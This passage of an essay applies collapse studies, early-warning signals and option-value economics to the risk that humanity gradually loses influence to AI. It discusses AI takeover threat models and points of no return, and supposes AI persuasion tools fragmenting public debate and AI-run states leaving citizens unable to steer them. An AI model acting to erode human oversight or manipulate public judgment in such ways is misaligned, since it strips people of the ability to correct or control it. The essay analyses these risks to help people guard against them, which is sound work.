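A third approach is to estimate how many people the island could feed. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to map gardens in which islanders had spread rocks to improve the soil. They found 0.76 square kilometers of rock gardens, less than a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, and calculated that these could feed at most 3,901 people. But 0.76 square kilometers is 76 hectares, and they used 760 in their calculation. With 76, the gardens could feed at most about 390 people. Either the islanders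 grew or caught most of their food elsewhere, or the images missed most of the gardens, so this method can't establish how many people lived there.

The forest's disappearance may also have been harder to see and prevent than Diamond assumed. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), Hunt and Lipo estimate that rats brought by the settlers could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years. If the rats ate 95% of the palm seeds, the forest couldn't have grown back. Islanders might then have lived among healthy old palms for decades while almost no young ones replaced them. Other researchers think the rats contributed little to the forest's loss compared with people. DiNapoli and colleagues say that palms weren't an important food and that gardens replaced them, so the islanders may not have considered the loss a disaster.

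It is also unclear whether anyone could have decided to save the trees. Lipo, Hunt and colleagues (2025) mapped the main statue quarry with drones and found 30 separate work areas, each with its own full set of carving features. In *Megalithic statue (moai) production on Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)*, they conclude that independent clans made the statues without a central authority. But the layout of a quarry is weak evidence of how clans managed forests, and independent groups can still agree on rules.

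Hunt and Lipo also worked on the radiocarbon and garden studies, so those studies and the two on rats and the quarry aren't independent of one another. A separate team did the genome study, which is the best single reason to doubt the collapse.

Deforestation limited how Easter Islanders could respond to trouble. Without large trees, they could no longer build canoes for long voyages, so they couldn't easily leave or get help. But there is no good evidence that this led to a disaster before Europeans came. The documented catastrophe came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of the population and smallpox followed. The population eventually fell to about 110.

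### Japanese forests and Dutch dikes

Other societies also overused their forests but recovered. In *The Green Archipelago*, Totman argues that Japan was heading for ecological disaster until the late 1600s, then began to plant and manage forests under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers. The ecologist Gerry Marten credits village cooperation, better forestry methods and timber markets, which strengthened one another. This feedback rebuilt Japan's capacity to respond, but slowly, and the country didn't finish replanting until the 1920s.

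Diamond's list of societies that managed their forests well includes both Japan, which had strong rulers, and the New Guinea Highlanders, who had no central government.

In the Netherlands, regional water boards have maintained dikes and canals since the 13th century. The boards collect their own taxes and inspect the dikes regularly, so flood protection doesn't have to compete with other public concerns for money and attention. Diamond attributes Dutch care to shared danger, since rich and poor both live on drained land below sea level and would drown if the dikes broke.

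Van Bavel, Curtis and Soens (2018) found in *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* that institutions in the Low Countries sometimes failed to adapt even when a community's survival depended on it. They tended to adapt only when floods hurt the interests of the rich and powerful. Shared danger may therefore prompt adaptation mainly because it threatens the people who make decisions.

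Even the Dutch were slow to act on flood risk in the 20th century. Engineers had warned that some dikes were too low before a storm broke through them in 1953 and drowned more than 1,800 people. The country then spent billions on stronger barriers, which it could do because the flood had left its tax base, engineers and institutions largely intact.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited a 2009 collection of essays disputing Diamond's account of collapse. The contributors argue that societies rarely end; more often they lose a government, move or change form, while the people and much of their culture continue. For example, Pueblo peoples left the Mesa Verde region in the 1200s, but their descendants live in New Mexico and Arizona today.

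The Rapanui's survival is a fair objection to the word "collapse," but a people can survive and still lose nearly all its influence. The Rapanui kept their language and identity after the 1860s, but Chile annexed their island in 1888, and for decades a sheep company ran most of it while the islanders were confined to one settlement.

Writers on collapse usually start with societies that collapsed and look for what they had in common. Suppose 200 societies faced a slow threat and 40 collapsed. If 30 of those 40 had leaders who could protect themselves from the threat, the leaders' safety looks like a cause. But if 120 of the 160 survivors also had such leaders, the share is 75% in both groups, and the leaders' safety made no difference. Diamond also discusses successes, but he chose those knowing the outcome too. Van Bavel and colleagues reduce this selection problem by studying one region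 with a common hazard and including places where institutions failed to adapt.

### How much of the loop the cases contain

In the full loop, a threat weakens a society's ability to respond, and the weaker response lets the threat do more damage. Both links are fairly clear in the last decades of the Western Roman Empire. When the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the government lost the taxes of its richest provinces, which could have paid soldiers to defend the rest. In 468, a huge fleet, paid for mostly by the East, failed to retake North Africa. Both links also appear on Rapa Nui after the 1860s, when the few remaining islanders could do little to keep outsiders from taking their land.

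But in both cases the threat was sudden and easy to see. Of the societies that faced slow threats, Greenland comes closest, but it is only an inference that losing trade weakened its ability to respond. Rapa Nui before European contact lost its long-distance canoes but apparently not its population. None of these cases therefore establishes that a slow, poorly understood threat led to the full loop, in which lost influence weakens a society's ability to respond and so causes further losses. This is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because bones, charcoal and ruins preserve very little evidence of what people failed to notice.

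## Points of no return and how to detect them in advance

A point of no return is the state beyond which particular actors can no longer restore what was lost with the means realistically available to them. It therefore depends on who is trying to recover, what they want back and what they can do. Lighter fishing might have saved cod stocks in the Northwest Atlantic before they collapsed in the 1990s. Afterward, a 30-year ban on fishing brought few signs of recovery, according to *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*. Governments had apparently passed the point of no return for a fishing ban, though perhaps not for other remedies.

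### Three definitions

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people trying to reduce the risk from AI should plan around the day they lose the ability to reduce it much. That day could come years before any takeover. In one example, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In another, AI persuasion tools make public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo later called such moments "AI-induced points of no return," to distinguish them from those a nuclear war or pandemic might cause.

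One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. If someone drops a ball and a net can catch it at up to 20 meters per second, the point of no return comes after about two seconds. If the net can catch it at twice that speed, the point comes after about four. Kokotajlo replied that the post had defined the point relative to a "we" with some influence to lose. The reader also doubted that anyone could pick out a single date in real life, since people usually lose influence through many small changes. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but the ball example also shows that people can postpone a point of no return by improving their ability to respond.

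Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, which they expect to be global. They don't say exactly what would make a loss effectively irreversible, and they leave where any thresholds lie as an open research question. Their phrase seems closest to practical irreversibility, in which nobody has the means or incentive to undo a change.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and will never again have realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI isn't enough. Failure to recover by some date doesn't prove permanence either, so 30 years of poor cod stocks wouldn't qualify. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way back would stay closed.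 This is a sensible standard for judging such claims, but it would work poorly as a warning because people may have to act long before anyone could meet it.

### Outside help and lost desire

Two imaginary countries show where these definitions differ. In the first, public agencies have lost everyone who could work without AI, but neighboring countries could send staff and train replacements. The second still has the staff, money and laws it needs to take decisions back from AI, but its people no longer want to.

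| Definition | Country that needs outside help | Country that no longer wants to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Past the point if "we" means its own citizens, but not if "we" includes the neighbors | Not past the point if the ability remains, though the example of persuasion tools suggests that ruined judgment counts as lost ability |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Unclear, because they describe a global loss | Probably past the point if nobody has a reason to change course |
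| Sienicki and Sienicki | Not permanently disempowered while help remains realistic | Unclear, because they don't say whether a remedy that nobody wants is realistic |

Outside help has rescued countries before, as when the Allies liberated occupied Europe. Humanity has no one outside it who could help, so the world would pass its point of no return when the last country able to help the others lost that ability.

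It is harder to tell whether a country that no longer wants to recover has passed a point of no return, because political will can come back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals. By this definition, people who could still be persuaded to rely less on AI, and could then do so, have kept control even if they choose not to use it. People have lost control if AI systems shape what they hear so thoroughly that no argument for relying less on AI can reach them, though from outside they might look just as content as the first group.

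### Passing the point before any visible harm

In the simple model of influence described earlier, a deadline can pass unnoticed. When pressure rises to 0.12, people have about 21 years to bring it back to 0.064 before they can no longer recover. If bringing it down takes ten years from the time they decide to, they have to decide by about year 11, when they have lost only 51% of their influence. If nobody notices the harm until the loss reaches 70%, in about year 19, they will be nearly eight years too late.

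Ordinary signs of success could hide citizens' loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, while its citizens found it harder and harder to influence its actions.

### How early-warning signals work

An early-warning signal is a measurable change that may precede an abrupt shift. The best-known signals come from critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it nears a threshold. Similarly, the same nudge moves a marble farther in a shallow bowl than in a steep one, and the marble takes longer to roll back to the bottom.

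In the model, the loss of influence x changes at the rate p − kx(1 − x), where p is the pressure and k is the strength of people's response. Near the resting point x*, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of k(1 − 2x*) a year. The recovery time, during which it shrinks by about 63%, is therefore 1/[k(1 − 2x*)]. With k at 0.4, recovery slows as follows:

| Pressure p | Resting loss | Threshold | Recovery time | Correlation between one year and the next | Typical size of fluctuations |
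|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 20% | 80% | 4.2 years | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| 0.090 | 34% | 66% | 7.9 years | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| 0.096 | 40% | 60% | 12.5 years | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| 0.099 | 45% | 55% | 25 years | 0.96 | 2.4 |

The last two columns apply if small random shocks of constant size keep disturbing the system. Because the effect of each shock lasts longer, each year resembles the year before more closely (rising autocorrelation). New shocks also arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so the fluctuations grow.

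These signals are attractive because people could detect them without knowing where the threshold is. A society that somehow measured its loss of influence at 40% couldn't tell from that number alone whether it was in danger, since the threshold depends on k. But if its recoveries were getting slower, it would have some reason to worry.

### Construction in Pueblo societies

In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (2021), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for these signals among maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States. Tree rings in old building timbers often show the year each tree was felled. The researchers counted these dates to track construction year by year from about AD 500 to 1300. Construction slumped several times, and the slumps coincided with changes in where people lived, what they built and how they made pottery.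 The study covers five of these transformations.

Scheffer and colleagues took the tree-felling record from before each slump, removed its slow trend, and measured the correlation between consecutive years in a moving window, usually 60 years long. The correlation rose before four of the five transformations, and fluctuations grew as well. They compared the results with 1,000 randomized versions of each record and estimated that chance alone would produce such a pattern about four times in 1,000.

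Drought doesn't explain most of these transformations. Poor growing conditions often passed without a slump, and one slump began before the drought of the mid-1100s. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing villages, inequality and violence wore down people's support for established customs, so that unrest after a bad harvest took longer to fade.

In the late 1200s, the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. This was the most dramatic transformation, but the signals before it were erratic and gave no clear warning. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to a worsening climate and pressure from outside. They may have missed a signal because the record for this period was so short that they had to use a 20-year window.

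The study is good evidence that human societies can show signs of slowing down, but tree felling is only an indirect measure of how people felt about their society. The signals also don't show whether an approaching change is good or bad. Scheffer and colleagues think the Pueblo transformations were probably overdue, because people had invested too much in their old ways to give them up easily. If a society that depended heavily on AI showed the same signals, its people might be about to lose more influence or regain some.

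### Why the signals often fail

Slow systems need very long records. In the model, the correlation between consecutive years rises from 0.79 to 0.92 as the pressure goes from 0.064 to 0.096. By a standard approximation, this difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 114 yearly observations at each level of pressure. Measuring more often would only shorten this to about 100 years, because the shocks take years to fade. The method is more practical for systems that recover quickly. If a benefits office's recovery from a surge in claims slowed from 4.2 days to 12.5, about four months of daily records on each side of the change would be enough.

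Researchers who study only known collapses can also overestimate how reliably a warning signal predicts one. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to the prosecution's reasoning in a criminal case that California's Supreme Court decided in 1968. The prosecution had argued that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description. The court reversed the conviction because there could still be a good chance that someone who did match was innocent. Likewise, a signal that appears before most collapses may also appear often when no collapse follows.

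Suppose 50 of 1,000 societies are approaching a threshold, and a warning signal appears in 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The signal will appear in 45 societies that are approaching the threshold and 190 that aren't, so only 19% of the warnings will be correct.

Studying only systems that collapsed can even produce apparent warning signals where resilience never declined. An unusual run of shocks sometimes pushes a stable system over a threshold by chance. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) explains that variance grows on the way to such an extreme deviation simply because the deviation is extreme. The Pueblo study has this weakness. Every period it examined ended in a slump, so it can't show how often the same signals appear when no slump follows.

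A fairer test of warning signals also includes cases that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether the signals distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapse from those that don't, and reports that they give no warning beekeepers could act on. Bee colonies differ from human societies, but they are much easier to measure, so this result should lower expectations for detecting collapse early in human societies.

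Other research has found further ways for the signals to fail:

- **Silent collapses.** Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, built simple ecological models in which the usual signals don't appear before a collapse. Predicting whether they will appear takes detailed knowledge of the system, which researchers often gain only afterward.
- **Permanent false alarms.** Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the signals but have no threshold to cross.
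- **Fast change.** Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in nonbiological systems, the strength of the signals depends partly on how quickly the transition happens. If AI raised the pressure on a society within a few years, a recovery time of 12.5 years would leave little opportunity to observe any slowing.

A sudden shock can push a society out of a resilient state and across a threshold without its recovery from disturbances slowing first. Boettiger and Hastings found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that detection can be unreliable even when a system behaves exactly as early-warning theory assumes. Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more real transitions. They recommend calculating in advance whether the available data could support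 a useful alarm.

Worse measurement can reverse a signal. Suppose the true correlation between consecutive years rises from 0.79 to 0.92, but a shrinking survey becomes so noisy that random error makes up 20% of the measured variance. The measured correlation would then be 0.92 × 0.8, or about 0.74, so it would appear to have fallen, as if the society were becoming more resilient. The fluctuations would still appear to grow, but it would be hard to tell how much of that growth came from survey error.

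### Indicators of human influence

People could try to measure their influence directly instead of looking for slower recovery. Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators, and Sahoo proposes signs that institutions are losing the capacity to challenge AI. Many of these don't depend on household surveys, but all can be misread.

| Indicator | Proposed in | How it could mislead | Where the data would come from |
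|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national output | Kulveit and colleagues | It could rise while people still decided how to use the income | Company accounts and tax records |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Kulveit and colleagues | Most of it might be routine, such as reordering supplies | Payment records |
| Complexity of new laws | Kulveit and colleagues | Laws can grow more complex for reasons other than AI | The published laws |
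| Time people take to decide, compared with AI | Sahoo | The gap widens whenever AI gets faster, even if people decide as well as before | Agencies' own logs |
| How long experts on prevention stay in their jobs | Sahoo | The average can rise because an agency has stopped hiring beginners | Personnel files |
| How often people challenge AI recommendations | Sahoo | Challenges also become rarer when AI makes fewer mistakes | Case files |

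Some of the other proposed indicators are harder to measure, such as how deep people's relationships with AI are, or whether policy is drifting toward goals that no group of citizens has endorsed.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. An indicator can therefore show that influence is falling without showing how close people are to a point of no return. Chin and colleagues add that measurements can fail because they are biased, too coarse or too late. The number of experienced staff, for example, can stay the same for years after an agency stops training enough replacements.

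Formal rights can also give false reassurance. Sahoo describes an institution that invites people to contest its AI's decisions and publicly logs every complaint, but its auditors are also AI systems and almost no complaint succeeds. Counting complaint channels would make this institution look accountable, so an indicator should count how many complaints change a decision.

An agency could check its staff's judgment more directly by planting errors among the AI's recommendations and removing any that staff missed before they affected anyone. If staff caught 80 of 100 planted errors one year and 50 of 100 equally difficult ones the next, their checking would have got worse, even if the AI had improved. The test wouldn't require national statistics, but the agency would need someone skilled enough to design realistic errors.

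### Practicing without AI

The most direct way for an institution to find out whether it can still work without its AI systems is to turn them off for a while. This kind of reversal drill could reveal a lost ability before the institution needs it.

Critical services offer some precedents for keeping manual skills, though the two described here did not involve modern AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency.

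Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 1,000 claims a day, 200 of them from people who urgently need money. Once a year, staff work without the AI for a week. They manage 300 claims a day in the first drill, 240 in the second and 192 in the third. By then the office can no longer handle all its urgent claims by hand, although its normal service may look better than ever. Managers could have predicted this after the second drill, because another drop of the same size would leave the office able to handle fewer than 200 claims a day.

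The drill would still be useful if national statistics were poor, because it produces its own evidence. But it would measure only speed unless someone could judge whether the decisions were right. If the office had lost the expertise to do that and asked another AI to grade the results, people would be relying on AI to tell them whether they could do without it. Auditors from another office or country could help if they had kept their own skills.

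A week is also too short to show whether staff could keep going for a year, and managers can prepare for a drill if they know the date. Longer, unannounced drills would reveal more but would delay more claims. A society could limit the delays by testing a few randomly chosen offices each year. It would also have to test connected institutions together, since a hospital that can work without its own AI may still depend on a supplier that can't. Drills also let staff practice, which could slow the decline they measure. But they can't show whether citizens would have the power, or the wish, to make the change permanent.

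### Agreeing on triggers beforehand

A warning does little good if people then spend years arguing about how to respond. They could agree in advance on a threshold for an indicator and on what to do when the indicator crosses it. In the United States, for example, unemployed workers can receive extra weeks of benefits once unemployment in their state passes a set level, without a new vote in Congress.

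Chin and colleagues note that several AI companies address loss of control in their safety policies, but the examples they give mostly concern what AI models can do and how they behave. A trigger for gradual disempowerment would have to track what people can still do. For example, the benefits office could promise to hire and train more staff if its staff processed fewer than 250 claims a day in a drill. That trigger would fire at the second drill, while staff could still handle the 200 urgent claims.

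The trigger has to leave enough time for the response and allow for measurement error. In the model, people who needed ten years to act had to decide by the time they had lost 51% of their influence. If their measurements might understate the loss by ten percentage points, they would have to act on a reading of 41%. Less accurate measurements require an earlier trigger, which will cause more false alarms.

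Missing data need their own rule. A train with a dead man's switch stops if the driver lets go of the controls. Similarly, a law could require action when an agency skips a drill or stops publishing an indicator, so that the agency couldn't avoid the trigger by measuring nothing. Such a law wouldn't protect against false figures or a government that redefined the indicator.

A government can also weaken or repeal the trigger. In 2011, the US Congress set up automatic spending cuts to push its members toward a deal on the deficit. They failed to reach one, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then relaxed the spending limits several times. People who receive extra unemployment benefits would object to losing them, but few people might defend a rule that protected human influence.

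## When to act if the capacity to act is declining

People who agree on a trigger in advance still have to decide how much evidence should set it off. They may adopt a remedy they didn't need if they act early, but the remedy may no longer work if they wait until they are sure.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it, and the economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. If people preserve a valley this year, they can still flood it next year, when they know more about what it is worth, but if they flood it now, they can't reverse the decision when they learn more. Preservation is therefore worth more than its expected payoff suggests. This extra value,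 called quasi-option value, comes from keeping the choice open until people know more.

Suppose a benefits office is considering closing its manual process and leaving all claims to AI. Closing it saves $2 million in the first year. After that, depending on how well the AI handles unusual claims, the office is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $16 million. The office can't reopen the manual process once it has closed, but in a year it will know which outcome to expect.

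| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Close now | 2 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 16 | $4 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then close | ½ × 20 − ½ × 16 | $2 million |
| Wait a year, then close only if the AI works well | ½ × 20 | $10 million |

A manager who saw only that closing the process now has a positive expected gain would close it and miss the better choice. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Here that difference is $8 million. It can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) points out that it also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

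Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for companies. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a stock option, which it gives up when it builds. They measured how much value being able to postpone adds to a choice between acting now and never acting. For the benefits office, it adds $6 million. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent. Traeger shows that they differ, but waiting is better here by both measures.

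### Why the argument cuts both ways

Delegating work to AI can be hard to undo, which is a reason to hold back, but restricting AI can also be hard to undo. Researchers may move abroad, companies may abandon projects, and a new agency's staff may defend its rules long after the reason for them is gone.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Lasting damage is a reason to act early. But a power company that installs expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait.

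In Pindyck's model, the harm from each unit of pollution rises and falls at random. Without this uncertainty, society should adopt a policy once the harm it would prevent equals its cost. With uncertainty, society should wait until that harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how the harm changes over time. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend and yearly volatility of 20%, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the cost. But the policy in this model works equally well whenever society adopts it, and a society whose capacity to act is declining can't count on that.

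Other models also give no general answer. Pindyck recounts the economist Charles Kolstad's finding that the prospect of learning more is a reason to pollute less now if cleaning up has no unrecoverable costs. If it has some, the prospect of learning more could justify either more or less pollution now. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible damage. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, says that a possible tipping point strengthens the case for acting early, but he offers no formula for how early.

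### A worked example

Suppose a threat is real with probability 0.4 and would cause a loss of 100 if nobody stopped it. Acting now is certain to work and causes a loss of 30. Never acting causes an average loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

People could also wait until they know whether the threat is real, and act only if it is. Let q be the chance that later action still works. Waiting costs 0.4 × 30 = 12 for the action, plus 0.4 × 100 × (1 − q) for the times it fails:

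cost of waiting = 12 + 40(1 − q).

| Chance that later action works (q) | Cost of waiting | Best choice | Value of restoring q to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20 | Wait | 8 |
| 0.55 | 30 | Waiting and acting now are equal | 18 |
| 0.4 | 36 | Act now | 18 |

If q starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, people can wait up to four and a half years for an answer. Once q falls below 0.3, acting is no longer worthwhile, so waiting that long is no better than never acting.

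More generally, let h be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of acting. If acting now is better than never acting, and late action is still worth trying, people should wait only if

h(1 − q)L < (1 − h)c.

The left side is the expected damage from acting too late. The right side is the expected saving from not acting needlessly, which is 0.6 × 30 = 18 in the example. A larger possible loss makes waiting harder to justify. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, q would have to be above 0.955 to justify waiting.

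People rarely learn the whole truth by waiting. Suppose their research detects a real threat 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. Even with q at 1, the average loss from waiting is then 21.2, with 13.2 from acting on alarms and 8 from real threats that the research misses. Waiting is better than acting now only if q is above 0.725, compared with 0.55 when people learn everything. If they would learn nothing, they have no reason to wait.

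Information and the ability to act are therefore each worth more when a society has the other. When q is 1, perfect research would save 9.2 compared with imperfect research, but when q is 0.4, even perfect research isn't worth waiting for. A society that repaired its statistics but let its inspectors go could learn about problems without being able to fix them.

The example so far assumes that people can drop a remedy they turn out not to need. If they couldn't repeal an unnecessary restriction, and it cost them another 20, acting now would cost 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 42. With q at 0.4, waiting would cost 36 and be the best choice. An expiry date could bring the cost of acting now back to 30, but lawmakers might let a restriction expire while people still needed it.

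### Maintaining capacity as a third choice

While they wait, people can spend money to keep q high, for example by training staff to decide claims by hand. In the example, keeping q at 1 is worth up to 18. If it costs 2 a year, the total cost exceeds that benefit after nine years of waiting. Some capacities, such as skilled inspectors and reliable statistics, are worth more than this because they help against many threats and are useful even if AI turns out to be harmless.

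In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a version of this for AI regulation. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to regulate well if they have to. They would collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire more experts than they currently need. One suggestion is a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

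Winter and Bullock also think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it because the stakes are so high, but high stakes alone don't justify that. In the worked example, capacity is worth at most 18 even if the threat would cause a loss of 1,000, because people could always act now for 30. But if nobody yet knew a remedy that works, keeping q at 1 could be worth up to 388, which is the expected loss of 400 minus the 12 it would cost to act later. The case for very large spending therefore depends on having no good remedy today. Winter and Bullock hold a view close to this, since they stress how little anyone knows about which rules would help.

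These proposals would mainly strengthen regulators who deal with the most advanced AI. They wouldn't keep claims officers in practice, pay local reporters or rebuild associations, all of which matter for correcting a gradual loss of influence.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

So far, the choice has been whether to act or wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask instead how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or disinformation that harms democracy. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become.

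Each year without a disaster gives society evidence that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The best path is therefore gradual, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and it usually speeds up as people grow more confident. In the example, a disaster would leave half of the sectors that have switched stuck with the new technology, and yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and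 almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. This result depends on how much people value the future. With a discount rate of 5% instead of their 4%, their formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower one, so the faster-growing technology should be fully adopted sooner. Even at 4%, the safest sectors should switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18.

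In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI that spreads disinformation. A tax on each sector could correct this if the government knew how much harm to expect in that sector. A simpler policy would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people had more reason to think it safe, and let other sectors choose freely.

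The case for slow adoption weakens under other assumptions, many of which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge:

- **Damage could be small.** If the technology is still worth using after a disaster, faster growth calls for faster adoption.
- **Rules could prevent misuse.** Rapid adoption may then be best.
- **People may have to use the technology to learn about it.** In the model, they learn equally fast whether or not anyone adopts it. Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024), in *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, study investors who learn faster the more they invest. Under some conditions, investing gradually is best, so a need for experience can favor small trials over both a ban and a rush.

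Two further assumptions fit gradual disempowerment badly. The model assumes that everyone knows when the disaster has arrived, so quiet years lower its estimated probability. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone would notice the disaster, 20 quiet years would lower that probability from 20% to about 15%, rather than to 8%. The model also assumes that the chance of getting stuck stays the same however long a sector has used the technology. If staff lose their skills over time, that chance rises, which strengthens the case for moving slowly or maintaining the old skills.

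### Objections to acting early

Early action can use up political support. If people accept a burdensome restriction and no harm follows, they may conclude it was unnecessary, even if it prevented the harm. But support can also fade while a government waits, and an agency created while the public is interested often outlasts that interest. Winter and Bullock argued in April 2026 that strict measures, such as a moratorium on building data centers, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, whereas California and New York had already passed transparency laws. Building capacity places fewer demands on the public, although voters' neglect of disaster preparedness suggests that politicians would get little credit for it.

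A government may also act on the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Months later, DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting an agency update definitions, or by choosing measures that are easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. But an agency that can redefine its own powers is harder for voters to control.

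Delaying the benefits of AI also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. In the worked example, the cost of acting includes the benefits people give up. If those lost benefits raised the cost from 30 to 40, acting now would be no better than never acting. They are a strong objection to slowing all uses of AI equally, but a weaker one to keeping a manual process running beside an AI system, because people would still get most of the benefits.

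Courts could instead make companies pay for harm after it happens. The economist Joshua Gans finds that this kind of liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. It lets companies experiment and doesn't require regulators to predict the harm. But someone has to notice the damage, trace it to a company and win in court. If people lose influence slowly, across thousands of organizations, nobody might have a case. A payment also couldn't restore skills that no one has anymore.

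The most serious objection to acting early is that officials could abuse the powers it creates. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military use as an example of officials apparently using powers meant for wartime or foreign adversaries against a domestic company. They recommend oversight by elected officials and suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

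Oversight is a weak safeguard if the people in charge of it are abusing the power. Hungary's parliament approved many of the measures that weakened Hungarian democracy. The kind of capacity therefore matters. An independent statistics office or a well-funded local newspaper helps people notice and resist abuse, while a power to shut down companies by decree can help a government commit it. Winter and Bullock similarly favor policies that help governments protect citizens without making citizens easier to threaten.

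### Tying AI progress to safeguards

In late 2026, the leaders of two major AI companies proposed slowing AI so that safeguards could catch up. Amodei argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly, and his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general.

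OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, calls for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can become. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

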